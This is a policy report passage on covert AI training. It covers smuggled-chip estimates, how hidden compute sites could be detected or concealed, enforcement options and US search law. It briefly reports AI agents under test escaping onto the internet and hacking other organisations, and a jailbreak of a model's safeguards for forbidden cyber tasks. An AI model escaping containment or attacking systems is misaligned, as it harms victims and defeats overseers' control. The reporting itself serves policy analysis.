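The other half of the estimate uses resale evidence from inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Dealers need customers, so reporters can find them. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. The simulation multiplies the number of dealers by annual sales per dealer, which range from about 200 to 12,000 chips in normal periods, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents,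 compared with 530,000 from the diversion evidence.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two estimates share several cases and both rely heavily on journalists. Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging their simulated values, giving more weight to diversion, and acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated.

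ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It takes its 2024 figure from a CNAS (2025) estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, and the resale calculation above also borrows from the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, and another court case could easily change it by as much.

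Trade records that name the chips reveal only a tiny part of this flow. The 50 shipments found by C4ADS (2026) were worth about as much as 450 H100s, less than a thousandth of the median of 660,000.

A smuggled chip may also have nothing to do with a covert AI project, since a well-known Chinese company could be using it to run a public chatbot. And a covert project may not need smuggled chips if it can rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than it estimates smugglers had brought in, but calls this the most uncertain part of its count.

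### Chips without a known owner

Researchers using public data have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China without a named owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Most of these chips are probably not hidden. A regional cloud company, a bank or a university may own a few thousand chips and have no reason to publish the number. The figures are based on sources available to outsiders, such as company reports, and a government that could demand Nvidia's sales records would learn more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden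 cluster.

The bound is loose because one operator would have to control every unexplained chip to reach it, and a million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 GW. But it omits any covert computing on chips with a known owner. A government might order a large technology company to lend it part of a data centre, or a company might secretly train a model on its own machines. Smuggled chips can also remain in sales records under the name of the buyer who diverted them.

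### How much a state could conceal

A determined government is harder to catch than a smuggler or a private company. Koopmanschap and Barten compare detection methods for four facility sizes, assuming about 1 kW of power per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Facility power | If the operator makes no effort to hide | If the operator actively conceals the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Mostly detectable | Difficult to hide, but analysts can't rule it out |
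| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly from satellite images | Analysts can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles a hospital or cold store in images and electricity records | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign outside the building | Harder still |

Evidence from documents and informants has no such clear cut-off, but it also becomes scarcer as sites shrink, because smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention.

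Several methods also need help that a hostile government won't give. Satellites can photograph any country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and obtaining electricity records normally requires a utility's cooperation. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help investigate an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country. An agency looking for a foreign state project therefore has fewer independent tests than one looking for a private project at home.

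The entries for concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents reflect how little researchers know about concealment and do not show that any such site exists.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much a state could hide under a treaty. In its Plan A scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to move all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the largest data centres would be easy to find by their size and power use. Investigators would trace the other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

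The group estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents today. In the scenario, the world total reaches about 200 million by the start of 2029, when the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of the world's AI computing power that the two countries could locate at 98.5 per cent.

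The forecast assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the agreement, that it does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan just as competently. Commerce's long delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is a reason to doubt the last assumption. An earlier start by China would also raise the figure. The range covers what China could take without leaving *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might strongly suspect some of the diversion.

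Smugglers have probably already exceeded the forecast's upper end. The median smuggling estimate is about 3 per cent of the world total, more than twice that limit. The comparison is imperfect, because the smuggling took place over about two years and served many buyers, but it suggests that the forecast depends on much better enforcement than exists today. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

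The estimates overlap and measure different things, so adding them together would be a mistake.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 FLOP they could perform at once, in 100 days | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 10 to 55 | Chips smuggled into China by anyone through 2025 |
| Ownership gap | About 1 million after further tracing | 35 | Chips with no owner known to the public |
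| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 | Fewer than 1 to 3 | Size of a concealed site that analysts can't rule out |
| AI Futures Project | 20,000 to 280,000 at today's world total | Fewer than 1 to 10 | Chips a state could divert under a treaty |

The danger of such a stock would depend on how quickly a small project could progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group calculated a covert project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The group reasons that computing power drives progress and the covert project would have very little.

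Better algorithms could shorten that time, and the group accepts that algorithms reach covert projects more easily than chips do. In the scenario, research on algorithms is restricted to try to prevent this, while the supply of monitored chips is allowed to grow.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. They note that few companies make the chips and that a search for large buildings would miss training if it were spread over many small sites. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would limit.

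The probability example gives another reason to start with chips rather than buildings. Investigators searching for buildings must pick out a suspicious one from thousands of lawful sites, whereas those accounting for chips check a list for any that are missing. A missing chip is a specific discrepancy that its last recorded owner can be asked to explain. Public data is already better suited to chip accounting. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders could name the owners of about 78 per cent of the world's AI computing power but had placed only 15 per cent in identified data centres, although the search for data centres covered only large sites and has since expanded.

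Koopmanschap and Barten add that if monitors could account for every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that. If 660,000 H100-equivalents remained hidden while the world total rose to 200 million, their share would fall from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. But the hidden chips would keep the same computing power until they wore out, and better algorithms would make that power more useful.

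Chip tracking can't replace an initial search for hidden chips, because records that begin after an agreement would not cover chips that smugglers had already moved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that successful verification depends on finding hidden capacity, because monitors would otherwise see only the chips that operators chose to show them. They still advise against concentrating research on this problem, since it may be easier to make progress on tracking new chips and monitoring known sites.

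Accounting also produces false alarms. If one entry in every thousand were wrong in a register of 20 million chips, 20,000 chips would appear to be missing or in the wrong place. That is more than two-thirds of the 29,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 run, so inspectors would have to resolve most of the clerical errors before they could tell whether a project of that size was hidden among them.

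## What authorities can do after a detection

After investigators rule out clerical errors and innocent explanations, authorities still have to stop the project, and a training run may end within weeks. Most of their available powers take longer than that. American prosecutors have often brought smuggling charges two years or more after the alleged scheme began, and European regulators have so far only asked questions. In June 2026, however, the United States made one company withdraw two AI models within hours, under a law that Congress wrote for exports, but such an order does not work on a foreign government.

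### From a records request to a prison sentence

An American export case usually starts with documents. BIS can subpoena a company's invoices and emails, and agents can ask a judge for a search warrant. In the ALX Solutions case, agents searched the company's office and seized the two defendants' phones, which contained messages about shipping chips to China through Malaysia, according to the US Department of Justice. Agents can also seize the goods if they are still within reach. In Operation Gatekeeper, they seized $50 million of Nvidia hardware and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). That was less than a third of the value of the chips involved.

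BIS can cut off a company's supplies without a conviction. A denial order bars the company from taking part in exports of American goods and bars others from supplying it with them. If BIS thinks a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order for 180 days without hearing from the company first. An Entity List entry is narrower and requires suppliers to apply for a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Both measures can stop further shipments, but neither retrieves or disables chips already delivered, so a project that has enough of them can continue.

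The fines can be large. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei and added a five-year denial order, which it suspended on condition that Seagate complied with the rules. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that, according to the Commerce Department, monetary penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. Eighteen times the Seagate fine alone would be $5.4 billion, so the department is probably comparing something narrower than total fines.

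A criminal breach of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice, and prosecutors often add smuggling and conspiracy charges. Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, could face 50 years on three counts, according to AFP's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the counts.

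Outlook India reports that, by the government's count, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations by November 2026. The public cases below are probably those six, since they involve 16 people and one company. Two of them received less press coverage. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) describes orders placed in the name of Thai companies, and Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes shipments through a front company called Janford Realtor.

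| Case | Defendants | Size of the alleged scheme | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2 people | Tens of millions of dollars | Arrests, August 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 3 people, 1 company | At least $160 million | One man and the company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 4 people | Hundreds of chips | Charges, November 2025 |
| Supermicro | 3 people | $2.5 billion | Charges, March 2026; one guilty plea, October 2026 |
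| Thai companies | 3 people | $170 million | Charges, March 2026 |
| Greg Lui | 1 person | More than $300 million | Arrest, October 2026 |

Ting-Wei Sun, whom the indictment calls a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice. His plea makes the account of dummy servers staged for a Commerce Department inspector considerably more credible, though his two co-defendants have not admitted anything.

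Sentences can fall far below the maximum. On 12 June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day makes the prisoner eligible for time off for good conduct, which federal law allows only on sentences longer than a year. Alan Hsu, who pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, faced up to 10 years in prison, and his company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain (FOX 4, *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*). In an older case involving other kinds of chips, an electrical engineer received more than five years, but an associate who pleaded guilty received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice.

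Prosecution may deter traders, but it has come far too late to interrupt a training run. In the Thai case, the seller's staff noted something "odd" about the buyer's emails in January 2024, and the arrests followed 26 months later. Lui allegedly shipped his servers in 2023 and 2024. At $30,000 a chip, $300 million buys about 10,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days. Whoever received the servers could have finished more than 20 such runs between the end of 2024 and Lui's arrest.

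### The letter that switched off two models

American law has no AI training licence that an agency could revoke, but the Commerce Department still forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. The order arrived on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

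The government was reportedly concerned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an unnamed White House official said that the government had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

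On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Fable became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, and nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

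Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter's legal basis is uncertain because answering a foreigner's question may not count as exporting the model. A user sees the answer but never receives the parameters, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treated remote use of software as outside the rules, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it.

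The government's best reply is probably that a rival could distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not enough. Under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although it relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few named countries. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

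The episode shows that an order based on a doubtful legal theory can still work for 19 days if the company chooses to comply. It is less informative about hidden training, because the order restricted the use of finished models and a covert project has no public service to switch off. BIS would have a stronger case for restricting access to a model's parameters, since giving a foreign researcher a copy probably does release technology. A letter restricting that access could remove foreign staff from a secret American project, but the American staff could keep training the model.

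### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the Union market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

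So far the Commission has used only the first of these powers. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

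The planned cases concern security incidents that both companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, not secret training or a missing notice. AI agents under test had got onto the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission wants to know whether the companies had assessed such risks properly and whether any of the victims were European.

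The companies could answer that the Act exempts research before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the courts accept this reading, the Commission couldn't act against a project that kept its model inside the building.

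The fines would also deter a covert project less than an established company. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million. One with a turnover below €500 million, which includes any company that has not yet sold anything, can be fined at most €15 million, about 2 per cent of the cost of the 29,000 H100s for a 10^26 run.

### Confronting a foreign government

A government that discovers another state's secret project can begin by complaining in private. This worked with Taiwan in 1988. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA, left for the United States, and Washington then pressed Taiwan to shut down the reactor at the centre of its weapons research. Taiwan gave in because it relied on American protection. China or Russia would have much less reason to give in, and the complaint would warn them that someone had found the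 site.

The accuser can publish its evidence instead, to win over allies or embarrass the other side. But good evidence usually reveals its source. Suppose that a secret project has 200 staff, that 20 of them could have taken a certain photograph, and that 15 knew the date of a certain training run. If the two groups are unrelated, only one or two people will belong to both, so publishing both the photograph and the date would nearly identify the informant. Publishing intercepted messages carries the same risk. In May 1927 British ministers read deciphered Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations. Moscow changed to a cipher that Britain couldn't break, and for years British codebreakers couldn't read most Soviet diplomatic messages.

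Agencies therefore look for a second source that they can disclose, such as a commercial satellite image of the same building. If the site is a small data centre in an ordinary office block, a satellite image may not reveal anything useful. Other governments then have to take the accusation on trust, and it has been harder to persuade them to do so since the American claims about Iraq's weapons.

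Inspectors could settle some of these disputes if a treaty let them in at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such "challenge inspections". Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. The governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter, so about five days may pass between notice and entry. In that time, a data centre's operator could stop a training run and delete the logs, but would struggle to remove the transformers and cooling towers of a 38 MW site.

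No state has requested a challenge inspection. The accusing state has to tell inspectors where to look, which may expose a source, and the accusation looks foolish if they find nothing. The accused state may also leave the treaty. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced within weeks that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was informative, but the inspectors did not get into the buildings. For AI, these problems are still hypothetical because no treaty gives anyone a right to inspect a data centre.

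Sanctions need no cooperation from the target, but they are slow and work best on countries that depend on imports. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with. The UN Security Council could not order sanctions against the most likely targets, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

### Sabotage and "mutual assured AI malfunction"

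The remaining option is to disable the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the prospect of such attacks already restrains the great powers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts with a state racing to build AI far more capable than people. Its rivals are in danger if it loses control of the system and may be dominated if it keeps control, so they won't wait to find out which happens. They can use hackers or bribed insiders to spoil a training run, or missiles to destroy a data centre above ground. Burying the largest data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that understands this should expect to lose its project before completion and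 would do better not to start.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also warn that a state could misread an attack and escalate needlessly, so they want the great powers to agree on these steps beforehand, build large data centres away from cities, and let each other inspect them. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections.

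The threat deters only if the rival can find the project in time:

chance of stopping it = chance of finding it in time × chance that leaders act × chance that the attack works

Chances of 60, 70 and 70 per cent, chosen only for illustration, multiply to about 29 per cent, and a determined government might accept that risk. The argument is strongest for a giant campus that anyone can photograph, and much weaker for a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which outside analysts can't rule out today. Smaller sites also cost less to put underground, and a leading model doesn't always need a giant site.

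False alarms are most dangerous when a government responds with force. In the example of 20,000 data centres, a site flagged by two independent tests had a 31 per cent chance of being covert. A government that attacked on that evidence would hit a lawful data centre about seven times in ten. Even correctly identifying a covert site wouldn't show that its model was dangerous, because a company training a chatbot uses the same chips in much the same way.

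MAIM demands better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it must strike first, on its own judgement of what a rival is about to achieve. The rival may see this as an unprovoked attack and respond in kind. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007 without starting a war, but Syria was far weaker than Israel. China and the United States could do each other enormous harm.

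Keeping sabotage secret makes it harder to use as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet they also value attacks that leave few traces, because training runs often fail on their own and sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. A laboratory that doesn't know it was attacked will fix the fault and try again, while one that expects attacks may blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

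Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran later installed many more. Sabotaging a training run would leave the chips intact, so the operator could restart from the last saved copy of the model. Once the run has finished, the attacker would have to find and destroy every copy of the model, each of which fits on a few disks.

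## Search, inspection and privacy law

A government that looks for covert AI projects on its own territory has to obey its own search laws. In the United States, the main one is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since 1967, judges have generally counted an official action as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Officials usually need a warrant for a search, but they can make observations that don't intrude on such an expectation as often as they like, without suspecting anyone.

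To get an ordinary warrant, agents must show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime. This requirement seriously hinders the search for secret training, because such training breaks no federal AI law. Agents need to suspect some other offence, such as chip smuggling or a false end-user statement.

### Photographs and thermal images

The Supreme Court case *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) involved a site similar to an AI campus. Dow ran a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan that had fences and guards, but much of its equipment was in the open air. In 1978, after Dow refused a second inspection of its power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over the plant and take about 75 pictures with a mapping camera. The Court held, five to four, that this was not a search. It compared the open areas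 of an industrial complex to an open field, which anyone may observe from a passing aircraft.

Cooling towers, generators and substations usually stand outdoors, so an agency can photograph them from the air without a warrant. The Court left some doubt about satellites, which it described as equipment "not generally available to the public", but that doubt has faded now that anyone can buy satellite images. These images, with 30-centimetre pixels, also show much less detail than the agency's 1978 photographs, which captured power lines half an inch thick against the snow.

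The Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) set a stricter rule for homes. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under strong lamps at his home in Oregon. They scanned the building from a car with a thermal camera and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. They used the scan, his utility bills and informants' tips to obtain a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. The Court held, again by five to four, that the scan was a search. Officers presumptively need a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by entering it.

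The government argued that the camera recorded only heat that had already left the building. Justice Scalia answered that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left a house. He distinguished the Dow photographs, reasoning that an industrial complex lacks the sanctity of a home.

A thermal image of a closed server hall falls between these two cases. The justices in Dow agreed that a company can expect privacy inside its covered buildings, and heat escaping through a roof reveals something about the interior. Drug Policy Facts' *Thermal Imaging* quotes Best and Elsea, two congressional researchers, who thought it unclear whether the Kyllo rule would apply to a barn or a private office.

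In 1995, before Kyllo, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a thermal scan of a similar building. An investigator had subpoenaed the electricity records of a property in Texas and found very high consumption in a room beneath a steel building. Officers then walked around the building with a thermal camera. The court allowed the scan because the officers had stood in an open field, though Kyllo makes that reasoning less secure. The gas turbines in Memphis were outdoors, so an agency could probably have taken the same thermal images of them without a warrant.

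Commercial property has less protection than a home because people don't normally conduct family life there and its owner has to expect some inspections. Officials still can't enter whenever they like. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant.

If the computers are in a house, the stricter rule applies. A typical large American house connection provides 200 amps at 240 volts, or 48 kW, and electricians normally keep continuous loads to 80 per cent of that. That load would power about 29 H100s, which could do 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model in 100 days. The law therefore protects most strongly the sites that are already very hard to detect, but an ordinary house can't power a much larger project.

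### Phone records and purchase records

Agents can often get records from a company without a warrant, under a rule called the third-party doctrine. In a 1976 case about bank records and a 1979 case about dialled telephone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply that doctrine to phone location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records from phone companies without showing probable cause. The Court held by five to four that obtaining them was a search, because the records followed him almost everywhere and a phone produces them without its owner doing anything. The Court called its decision narrow, and according to Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it does not address security cameras, other business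 records that might reveal location, or collection for foreign affairs and national security.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the rule to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to supply data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first gave anonymous data for 19 devices, then more data for nine of them, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

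The Court ruled six to three that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would also have found the search unreasonable. She objected that officers could choose which phones to investigate further without returning to a magistrate, and that they narrowed their requests only because Google insisted.

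A geofence around a suspected data centre would therefore be a search, and it could collect data from people who work next door. Investigators would find it harder to justify than the police in Virginia did, because those police knew that someone had committed a robbery. The ruling concerned data that police had demanded from Google, so it doesn't settle whether agencies may buy similar records from brokers.

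Chatrie matters less for tracing chips. The cases on bank records and dialled numbers remain good law, so agents can still subpoena invoices, shipping papers and payment records, which provided much of the evidence in the known smuggling cases. In dissent, Justice Alito warned that the Court's reasoning could reach a person's Amazon purchases. Applying it to a company's order for 1,000 servers would be a bigger step, because the invoice belongs to the seller as much as the buyer and contains little about anyone's private life.

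### Two disputes over smart meters

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that an Illinois city's public electric utility conducted a search when it collected smart-meter readings from homes. The meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, the utility kept the data for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. The court reasoned that the readings can reveal when people sleep, when they go out and which appliances they use. It doubted that the third-party doctrine applied, because people who want electricity have no real choice about sharing the data.

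The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable. The utility's own staff collected the data to run the grid and reduce costs, and the city had promised not to share it with the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or the police could get them more easily. A programme to find covert computing in homes would lack the main features that made the city's search reasonable.

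Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the court treated the readings as a search only until such meters come into general public use. Most American electricity customers now have smart meters, so another court might rule differently.

For more than a decade, Sacramento's public utility helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them customers' electricity data. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that represented the customers who sued, police asked the utility several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers. The utility looked for high monthly consumption and suspicious patterns in hourly readings, and it gave police more than 33,000 tips.

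Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ended a practice in January in which police regularly asked a utility for the customer records of whole postcodes. California's Public Utilities Code requires the utility to keep customer information confidential. The utility had relied on an exception for ongoing investigations, but it had preprinted the claim of an ongoing investigation on the form police used. The judge found that repeatedly searching everyone's records in the hope of discovering a crime was not an investigation.

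The customers won only part of their case. The judge rejected their claim under the California constitution and all their claims against the city, and granted relief to only two people. EFF disagrees with the constitutional ruling, arguing that the utility searched detailed data on the police's behalf. The case could still be expensive for the utility, because EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) asked for $1,382,745 in fees, multiplied by 1.5, or about $2.1 million.

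Neither case decides whether police may search the meter readings of businesses. The Naperville judges relied on the privacy of the home, which a data centre doesn't have. The Sacramento order covers "customer information" and isn't limited to households, so a postcode-wide search for data centres would probably break the same Californian law. Police could still ask about one warehouse if they had evidence that someone there had committed a crime.

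### Trackers and the border

*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a suspected drug dealer in Washington, DC. Agents fixed a GPS device to the car he used and followed it for 28 days. They had a warrant, but installed the device a day after the warrant's deadline and outside the area it covered. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority opinion relied on the agents' physical intrusion on private property to gather information. Five justices also expressed concern about long-term tracking itself.

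Agents may avoid that problem if a server builder lets them put a tracker in a crate before the buyer owns it. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), drug agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether with the seller's consent. The Court allowed the installation but held that agents needed a warrant to monitor the beeper inside a private house. It is less clear from the ruling whether they would need one to monitor a tracker inside a server hall.

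Customs officers can routinely search goods entering the United States without a warrant, and appeals courts have applied the same rule to goods leaving it. The government has argued that this border exception also lets agents install trackers. In *United States v. Ignjatov*, agents had attached a tracker to a lorry arriving from Canada and followed it inside the country. A federal judge in California rejected the government's argument in 2018, but that decision does not bind other judges.

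The government's claim is probably stronger for exports. Congress has given export agents the power to inspect and seize suspicious shipments, and a tracker that leaves the country with a server soon stops recording movements on American soil. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search in Mexico of property belonging to a foreigner with no substantial ties to the United States. A Malaysian company might therefore be unable to invoke the amendment, but tracking the company's goods could still break Malaysian law.

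| Method | Data centre or warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Looking from an aircraft | No warrant for outdoor areas | No warrant for what is visible from lawful airspace |
| Thermal image | Probably no warrant for outdoor equipment; unclear for a closed building | Warrant |
| Purchase and bank records | Subpoena | Subpoena |
| Phone location records | Warrant | Warrant |
| Detailed meter readings for police | Unclear; state law may forbid it | Probably a warrant |
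| Tracker on property inside the United States | Warrant, unless the owner consents before the sale | The same, with a warrant to monitor it indoors |

### Inspecting the inside of a building

An agency can sometimes get a warrant without suspecting anyone of a violation. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm against its owner's wishes. But the Court said a judge could issue an administrative warrant if the agency chose the site under a general, neutral plan. Random audits of AI chips could fit that model if Congress first passed a law that set rules and gave an agency the right to enter and check compliance.

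In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors don't need even an administrative warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the scheme gives owners notice of inspections and limits inspectors' discretion. Justice Powell, dissenting in part in *Dow*, explained that detailed rules can replace a warrant because the owner knows to expect inspections.

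*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Court struck down the ordinance five to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards.

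Data centres are currently regulated more like hotels than mines. They follow building, tax and environmental rules, but no federal law comprehensively regulates their computing. Congress could try to change this with a permit system like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. The government would have to argue that frontier training poses a clear and significant risk to the public, a risk the Court did not find in running a hotel. A permit system would be much more useful for declared data centres than hidden ones, because inspectors would first need grounds to believe that a building presented as a furniture warehouse belonged to the regulated industry.

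A right to prior review could also give an operator time to delete its logs. The Court addressed a similar problem in Patel, saying that police who suspect tampering can guard a hotel register until the review takes place and can obtain a warrant without telling the hotel. A computer log would be harder to guard because someone could delete it remotely. Inspectors would probably need to copy it at once under a court's supervision.

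Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the U.S. government must ask a site's owner for consent before foreign inspectors can enter. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection.

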